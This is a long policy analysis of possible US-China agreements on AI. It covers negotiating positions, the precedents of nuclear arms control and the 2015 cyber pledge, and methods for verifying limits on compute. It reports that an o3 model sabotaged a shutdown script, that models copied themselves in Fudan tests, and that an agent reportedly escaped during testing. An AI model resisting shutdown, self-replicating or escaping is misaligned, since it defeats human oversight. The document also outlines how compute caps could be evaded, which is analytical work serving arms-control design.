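
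### Limits agreed from behind

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear policy, said in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) that Chinese strategists are deeply sceptical of arms control and see it as a tool that the stronger party often uses to undermine the weaker one. He added that Chinese officials lacked the expertise to draft their own concrete proposals, which would make them even warier of American drafts.

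China also has historical reasons for suspicion. The Diplomat's *Will Trump's Arms Control Dreams for China Come True?* (2020) argues that Beijing is very unlikely to accept terms that "lock in" American military superiority, especially while its own position is improving. Such terms would also remind the Chinese public of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in which Western powers made China give up territory, control of its tariffs and the right to try foreigners in its own courts.

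How much this objection matters depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and Chinese companies have 20. A freeze would be hard for Beijing to accept because it would preserve the American lead of five to one. A common ceiling of 120 units would let China catch up, but Washington would find it hard to agree to give up its lead.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the gap keeps narrowing, China will have less reason to fear that a limit on models would keep it in second place, but a limit on compute would still worry it because American companies have many more advanced chips.

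Chinese analysts also suspect that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed think tank, argues in East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* that some Americans portray Chinese AI as a security threat to justify holding China back. Bessent has given them some evidence. According to the Fudan University researchers, he said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put "U.S. values" into its models and "roll those out to the world".

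Cai Cuihong, another Fudan scholar, has proposed terms that would address this suspicion. She would accept mutual exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but says China will not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy by aisafetychina, summarises her views and those of several colleagues. Her terms rule out an American test that only Chinese models must pass, but they leave plenty to negotiate, such as a test that both countries design and use.

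### The same reasoning in nuclear policy

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon put the number in the low 200s in 2020 and now expects more than 1,000 by 2030. To get there, China would have to add roughly 100 a year, but the Pentagon's latest assessment reported slower production. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

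China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. But SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even if it reached 1,000 warheads, it would be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If he is right, American pressure to stop building could strengthen that belief. Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy, so they would struggle to negotiate about it.

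In its white paper, Beijing asks the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first. Other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Beijing does not specify how far the Americans and Russians would have to cut, so it can decide later whether they have done enough. China also prefers to be open about its intentions, such as its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never published the size of its arsenal. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) warned that the document would disappoint readers who wanted more detail, but said such openness was never likely. Secrecy protects a smaller force more than a larger one, because an enemy that knew where every weapon was might hope to destroy them all.

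On October 16 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, repeated Beijing's refusal, saying that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, Sputnik reported. Five weeks later Xi agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks. The two positions are compatible because Xi accepted a confidence-building measure without dropping his objection to arms control.

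China has also shown that it will suspend talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024, Beijing put off a second round of nuclear consultations because Washington had approved four packages of military equipment for Taiwan, worth just over $1 billion, since the first round (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suggests that Beijing also acted because earlier official and unofficial talks had gone badly.

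Military contacts have had the same problem. China cut off several of them in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is worrying because the incident channel would matter most during a crisis. It would be safer if both governments agreed in advance to keep the channel open during disputes, as the American and Soviet navies did with their yearly reviews.

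### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

The closest precedent for a Chinese promise about AI is the one Xi made to Barack Obama on September 25, 2015. Each president said his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. They also set up a hotline and a dialogue in which senior officials were to meet twice a year. Obama had strong leverage because his administration had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions.

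The best-known measurement is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), which examined 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye, an American security company, believed were based in China or working for it. Break-ins fell from dozens a month to a handful by the spring of 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye credited several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Xi may therefore have promised something he already wanted, since freelance hacking by his officers embarrassed him and enriched people outside his control.

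Some hacking continued throughout. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected an attempt to hack an American company the day after the announcement. By late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December, American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations.

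Explanations for the pledge's decline vary. Cyber theft seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to detect, so part of the early improvement may have been better concealment. The trade war that began in 2018 also left China with less to lose. The dialogue that monitored the pledge met only once after Trump took office and then lapsed. The wording was weak from the start because whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's intentions, and a stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an aircraft company.

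An agreement on AI could have all of these weaknesses. A promise not to let AI make "major" military decisions would cover secret conduct, depend on a word whose meaning is disputed, and rely on a dialogue that has produced one meeting. The cyber pledge probably did some good for a year or two, while Washington was watching closely and had sanctions ready.

### How Beijing reads Trump

Chinese leaders do not publish their opinions of Trump, so outsiders infer them from what the government does and what it lets commentators write. After the Shenzhen summit, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option". She thinks officials in Beijing blame the latest chip restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration, according to China Money Network. When Trump called Xi his friend at the summit, he was sitting beside Bessent and Secretary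 of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions.

Trump's remarks also suggest he is open to persuasion. On his way home from Beijing in May, he first said that chip controls "didn't come up", then said that they did and that "something could happen on that". But Rubio told NBC News soon afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

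Beijing has good reason to deal with Trump soon. A new Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks China sees "a storm coming" from Democrats who want stricter chip controls.

China has equally good reason to doubt that a deal would last. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings but said China should not have "excessive illusions" that summits will change American policy. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, was more cynical in July. He said Trump wanted the AI talks for the midterm elections, and predicted that they would produce "toothless" clauses and that containment would become more obvious after the vote (Asia Times, 2026). The new chip rule came 13 days after the elections and, despite its domestic causes, would have looked like confirmation to Chinese readers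 who already believed Chen.

A government in this position should want immediate benefits and avoid promises that are hard to take back. Xi's conduct fits this. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* concludes that his idea of "strategic stability" seems designed to extend the trade truce and gain time for China, which hopes to prevent new tariffs and export controls and reduce American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue and an incident channel help keep relations calm while requiring China to give up little. Strict limits on Chinese laboratories would require it to give up a great deal, and the American concessions it received in exchange might disappear in 2029.

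### Does China negotiate in bad faith?

NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". It says American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It also argues that China wants limits because it is behind.

China's record on earlier commitments is mixed.

| Commitment | Who can check it | Record |
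|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | 701 inspections by the end of 2024, by China's count, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests | Monitoring stations and foreign intelligence | Washington alleges a small test in June 2020, which China denies |
| Voluntary reports on separated plutonium | Nobody outside China | No reports since 2017 |
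| Cyber theft pledge, 2015 | Foreign intelligence and security companies | Fewer break-ins at first, then accusations of large violations |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Anyone with trade statistics | Less than 60% of the promised total |

The chemical weapons inspections are the best evidence against NIPP's argument. Beijing says it has received more of them than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not object on principle to foreign inspectors in civilian factories. The convention bans chemical weapons for every member, so joining did not hold China to a smaller arsenal than its rivals. However, inspectors mostly visit declared sites, so the number of inspections does not rule out secret work elsewhere.

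The Phase One trade deal shows that easy checking does not guarantee compliance. Judging by its overall record, China seems more likely to abandon promises when they no longer suit it and breaking them has few consequences than to plan to cheat from the start. Washington would need much the same safeguards in either case.

NIPP's claim that Chinese companies would ignore regulations is weaker, because they already obey many. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a government standard, developers should test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

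These rules show that Beijing can control its companies, which matters for any agreement. They are much weaker evidence that it would restrain frontier models, since they deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and fraud. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers the risks that AI could escape human control or help people develop weapons, but it is voluntary. Leading Chinese developers have also published less about these dangers than the best American developers have. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades for safety.

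Chinese scientists have taken extreme AI risks more seriously than China's rules would suggest. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement of "red lines". They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. That December a team at Fudan University told two openly published models to make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers had supplied the tools and the instruction, so the trials don't show that the models would copy themselves unprompted. Still, the team published an alarming result about a leading Chinese product, which is hard to explain if Chinese safety research exists only to slow down Americans.

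People closer to the government are also concerned. CICIR warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Xiao cites an accident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model reportedly helped contain it.

None of these experts can commit Beijing to anything, and Xiao says they have fewer and fewer chances to meet Americans directly. She wants places to meet where researchers need not fear that taking part will hurt their employers or make later travel harder. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, sees value in even a limited official dialogue because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top" to begin talking.

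## Whether limits on AI could be checked

On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on how the US and China could check each other's promises about AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could let the two governments cooperate on more cross-border risks.

How well governments could verify an AI agreement depends on what it commits them to. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assess several kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They think governments could already verify a joint project to which each contributes money or chips. Governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of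 rules on AI weapons even then.

### Finding data centres and counting chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites of that size need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size.

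Electricity records help too, because data centres use power steadily day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and outsiders can't see the records without the local utility's cooperation. A government that deliberately disguised a site could defeat both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

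Counting chips provides a separate check. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report its sale, shipment and installation. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number in declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

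A server at a known location can also check roughly how far away a chip is. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that researchers have built a rough version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot locate a chip that is switched off, and a smuggler could manipulate the timing or take over a server.

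Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, which legislators may add to this year's defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to make exporters use location checks, inspections or similar measures. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

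A chip-tracking system built to enforce American export controls would be a poor basis for an agreement with China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown features. Beijing would probably want to help design any tracking system it accepted.

### Inspections, and how New START used them

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February, combined three kinds of checks. Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Each country also notified the other when it moved or changed any of them. Finally, each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened it, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could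 count them without learning their design. By early 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Inspectors knew from the lists what they should find, and the inspections gave each country a reason to report honestly. An AI agreement could copy this system. Owners would declare their chips and report transfers, and foreign inspectors would visit data centres at short notice to check a sample of serial numbers. If 5% of the chips at a site were fakes, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time.

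Inspectors would also have to recognise fake hardware. American prosecutors this year charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved fooling inspectors with non-working copies of servers that carried false serial-number stickers, and having one defendant pose as a law firm's assistant, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on to check that they work. They could also tell an owner to deliver a particular chip to a nearby office within 48 hours. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now fake a live video.

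The timing of inspections also matters, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Short notice was central to New START for the same reason. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This makes inspections the most promising early method, if both governments can tolerate the risk of exposing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is a precedent for some openness.

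### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still does not know what the chips are computing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night.

Inspectors could use power meters to help check limits on AI, because every calculation uses energy. But an operator can change how much energy each calculation takes, such as by using less precise numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. They found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity without producing a suspicious reading. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and tightly restrict how the machine operated, that figure fell to about 6%. Meters are therefore useful mainly alongside other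 checks.

Other software is meant to recognise AI training from a chip's activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that were 95% accurate when the chip's operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

A more ambitious method would record the data that moves through the network. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

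1. Both countries inspect a recording device and install it on the data centre's network cables.
2. The device makes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but it would not match if the operator later altered the data.
3. The operator declares what it ran and sends the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both countries have secured.
4. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

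*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a version that records all data entering or leaving a cluster of chips. It would not reveal a cluster that its owner had not declared.

AI chips could also keep records themselves. Some already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted these features with Anthropic to test AI models confidentially, but they doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government.

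### People who might report a violation

A secret training run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews by inspectors and programmes that let employees report narrowly defined violations in private. Neither requires new technology, but the success of both depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

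An employee in either country who reported a secret military project would face severe risks. A Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors, for example, could be charged with espionage. An agreement would at least have to make such reports legal and offer the employee's family somewhere safe to live. Even then, governments could choose loyal staff for secret work, so an absence of reports would be weak evidence that no secret project existed.

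### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Estimated time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Reliable detection of large, undisguised sites | A way to find small or disguised sites | Satellites usable now; power data needs local cooperation |
| Chip counts | Sales records and public estimates | A shared register | Feasible now if chipmakers cooperate |
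| Location checks | An H100 prototype | Wide use and protection against faked timing | About a year; up to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| On-site inspections | Use in American export enforcement | Access for a rival's inspectors | About a year for export checks; high labour costs |
| Network recorders | The basic components | A tested system and a neutral data centre | Months for the devices at best; a few years for the system |
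| New meters inside chips | Counters that an operator might alter | A secure working version | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Whistleblower programmes | Examples in other fields | Legal protection in both countries | Little preparation |

Ansari concludes that the hardware most useful for a treaty is also the least developed. If work on secure meters had begun when he published in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

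These estimates assume that people do the work. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government's AI testing centre to lead an industry consortium to build and test prototypes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, figures at major AI developers asked Washington in July to support such tools.

### An example: capping a training run

Suppose the two countries agreed that no single training run could use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, made American developers report runs above that level. An Nvidia H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, one chip does this much in a day:

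9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 operations.

Reaching the cap would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,500 chips running for 90 days. The H100 is about as fast as these chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what satellites can find apply here too.

The choice of cap makes a large difference. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit, in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

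| Cap on one run | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Would satellites find an undisguised site of that size? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 325 | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 operations | 3,250 | Unlikely |
| 10^26 operations | 32,500 | Yes |
| 10^27 operations | 325,000 | Yes |

The strictest caps are the hardest to check from outside. That helps explain why Scher and colleagues propose gathering AI chips in monitored facilities and monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

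Even the 10^26 cap is easy to evade if satellites are the only check. A developer could split the run among four sites with about 8,100 chips each, each too small for satellites to find reliably. If the slower connections between sites wasted a fifth of the compute, five such sites would be enough. The developer could also train at a single site with 8,000 chips for a year.

The developer could also hide the run in a declared data centre. If Kimpson and colleagues' 41% result held for newer chips, a site with 100,000 chips could secretly do the work of 41,000 chips without producing a suspicious power reading, and reach the cap in about 71 days. Or the developer could train a model in stages and declare each stage as a separate run. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to all the compute used to make a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from.

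Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if neither country cheated. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that initially needed 32,500 chips for 90 days would need 10,800 after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. After about 13 months, a site too small for satellites to find reliably could train it. To keep restricting the same abilities, the two governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and each cut would make violations harder to detect.

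A cap of this kind could probably slow the largest projects for a few years if inspectors could enter declared data centres and the governments revised the limit often. It would be much less effective as a permanent ban on a dangerous ability.

### Whether chips can be counted like warheads

Some researchers doubt that nuclear verification is a useful model for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards. Nobody can yet examine a neural network and prove to every expert's satisfaction what harm it might do.

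The usual reply is that inspectors can count chips instead, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

This reply works for limits on quantity, such as a ceiling on data centres, but less well for promises about what a model can do, because compute is only a rough guide to ability. New START also relied on a rough guide, since it counted warheads without measuring their explosive power. But better algorithms don't make warheads more powerful, whereas they can let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

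China's chip industry is a more serious problem for the reply. Chinese companies already buy many of their AI chips from domestic makers such as Huawei. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's chips, so TSMC's records do not cover them. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use memory of its own design, which would weaken memory as another control point. Kessler, the senior Commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That was small compared with American supplies, but it was an intelligence estimate rather than a count.

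Small errors in such estimates could matter as production grows. Suppose China made a million AI chips a year, each a third as fast as an H200, and American analysts undercounted them by 10%. The 100,000 uncounted chips would have the computing power of about 33,000 H200s, enough to reach the 10^26 cap in 90 days.

China's chip factories are still few and large. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Inspectors could therefore count Chinese chips, but only if Beijing let them into the factories. Beijing would want similar access to American companies' records, and perhaps to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would be politically explosive.

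More Chinese compute would also require stricter inspections. In Gan's model of a pause, deterring a country six months behind from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring if that country has as much compute as the leader. The best time to agree on a count is therefore before China's output grows much further, though Beijing would then have to accept one while still behind.

### Promises about conduct

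Governments can only partly check a promise to report AI incidents. Each knows when it receives a warning, but it can learn that a warning was never sent only if it finds the intrusion itself and traces it to the other country, which may take months.

The November pledge that humans will take part in military decisions is even harder to check. As of late November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

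If a drone needs an officer's permission before it fires, a software update could remove that requirement without any change visible in satellite images. Inspectors could confirm the requirement by reading the software, but only for one drone on one day, and few armed forces would show a rival how their weapons choose targets. Because of these technical and political obstacles, Harack and colleagues make weapons the main exception to their optimism.

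Records might help after an accident. Each military could log who approved every strike and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so that neither could secretly rewrite its entries later. If a strike caused a crisis, the military that launched it could show the other the relevant entry. But the entry would show only that someone had approved the strike, not how much time the officer had, what the officer knew or whether refusing was a real option. A military that wanted to cheat could also leave a strike out of the log.

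Nuclear arms control did not solve this problem either. New START limited weapons but did not regulate how either president would decide to use them. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither could check whether the other had complied, and both could have restored the old targets within minutes.

The pledge on military AI could still affect behaviour if both armed forces published the same definition of a "major" operation and told each other who must approve one. Officers on each side would then know what to expect from the other, and could ask questions when an operation they could see did not fit the rule.

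## Competing proposals for what to negotiate

Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres long before they could check what the chips compute or how an army uses its AI models. Analysts disagree about how much that delay matters and whether a slower AI race would help or hurt the United States. Their proposals range from refusing any limit to rebuilding the whole relationship with China.

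### Refusing limits

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any arms control for AI. They expect China to cheat, and they also think AI is unsuited to arms control. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They fear China's plans for governing AI would spread American technology in the same way.

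This argument is stronger against limits on what models do than against limits on the amount of computing power. Dodge and Hochberg say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre without knowing what the chips were doing.

A harder problem is that a better American model might stop a Chinese attack but would not help if it were itself out of control. They write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one", yet they also describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

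The R Street Institute recommends that the United States talk to China but sign no agreement, citing two earlier treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers capped the tonnage of their battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the other navies had already planned around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

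The naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention do not quite support a rule against signing agreements. In the early 1930s the US Navy had fewer ships than the treaties allowed because Congress had not paid for them, so the treaties were only part of what held it back. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it shows the risk of bans that nobody can check. Even the Moscow-Washington hotline, which R Street offers as a model, began with a signed memorandum.

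R Street answers that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a research programme that complies with an agreement looks the same as one that violates it. This objection is largely right for promises about conduct, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions. But putting such a promise in writing would have few downsides and could prevent misunderstandings.

### Pressure first

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends limiting talks to safety and making chip controls much tighter. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and worked on Russian arms control in Trump's first term. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with AI, and that it will use safety talks to seek American chips as long as it believes it can catch up.

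Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and that closing the loopholes in chip controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He also wrote that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, widening the gap from eight months to 24 would reduce China's capability from a quarter of America's to one sixty-fourth. He argues that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would comply for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating.

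He does not explain why Washington would accept limits when it has such a large lead, and he concedes that China would have "little leverage". The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1962, and the superpowers did not cap them until 1972, after the Soviets had caught up.

Chinese memories of that period are another obstacle. McGuire writes that Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes encountering the same attitude in Beijing. When he mentioned the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban missile crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If China felt weaker, it would have more reason to see American proposals as a trap.

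The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that aggressive American policy could trigger a conflict and undo progress on AI safety. So far, events fit McGuire's view better. Washington moved to restrict China's access to rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump, though agreeing to a meeting is much easier than agreeing to a limit.

McGuire defends his plan mainly by comparing it with two alternatives. Washington could help China catch up and trust it to behave, or it could wait for a disaster on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. He points out that the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed that crisis within nine months, but he does not want to rely on another crisis.

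### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease export controls on advanced chips and Beijing would promise stronger AI safety measures. Biden's team refused such a trade. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, and that chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". McGuire's more practical objection is that Washington would have to hope that China kept its promise and did not turn its new capabilities against the United States.

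Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also rejects the trade but gives little direct argument for doing so. The rest of his article suggests a reason, which is that both governments now recognise the most extreme risks. If China has its own reasons to reduce them, Washington should not have to offer it anything in return.

China could also drop its safety rules at any time after receiving the chips, and Washington could not take the chips back. With 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a developer could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about every 29 days for as long as the chips worked. Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be safer, because the supplier can cut off access.

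The best argument for trading chips for a safety commitment is that Trump already allows H200 exports for a 25% fee, and the commitment might be worth more than the money. But Beijing has held back chips that Washington approved and would probably prefer a promise of no new restrictions, which would limit Washington's future options.

### Cooperating on shared dangers

Other proposals fall between these positions and call for cooperation on a few dangers that threaten both countries. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a chance to cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly argue that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

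Singer's proposal is the most specific. He would start talks by discussing how each country tests models for extreme risks, including how it organises "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Officials would not share specialist knowledge of biology or reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He thinks such talks are more promising than in 2024 because Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

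Agreement is difficult because governments also do some of the things they fear from criminals. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets in 2025, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. A test that finds weaknesses in a bank's software could also help a spy break in.

Biological threats may therefore be a better first subject for talks than hacking. Neither government would gain from a terrorist group making a pathogen, and an agreement to prevent it would not require either to give up a method that its spies use every day.

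Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep AI safety talks separate from trade talks. She wants each government to know enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. The same two officials currently handle both tariffs and AI, which is a poor fit for her proposal.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The incident channel could become the first part of such a pact. For example, if an AI agent escaped onto outside computers, its government would have to warn the other government and halt the model's training until the developer fixed the fault.

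Each country could also pass its own rules in parallel. Emily Otto of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that the United States should lead by example and bar American laboratories from fully automating their research. She thinks either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself in a dangerous direction.

Critics would answer that Chinese laboratories might continue automated research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Parallel rules therefore work best when each country would benefit from its own rule even if the other did nothing. Secure test environments meet that standard, but a ban on automated research may not.

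### Trading throttling for pacing

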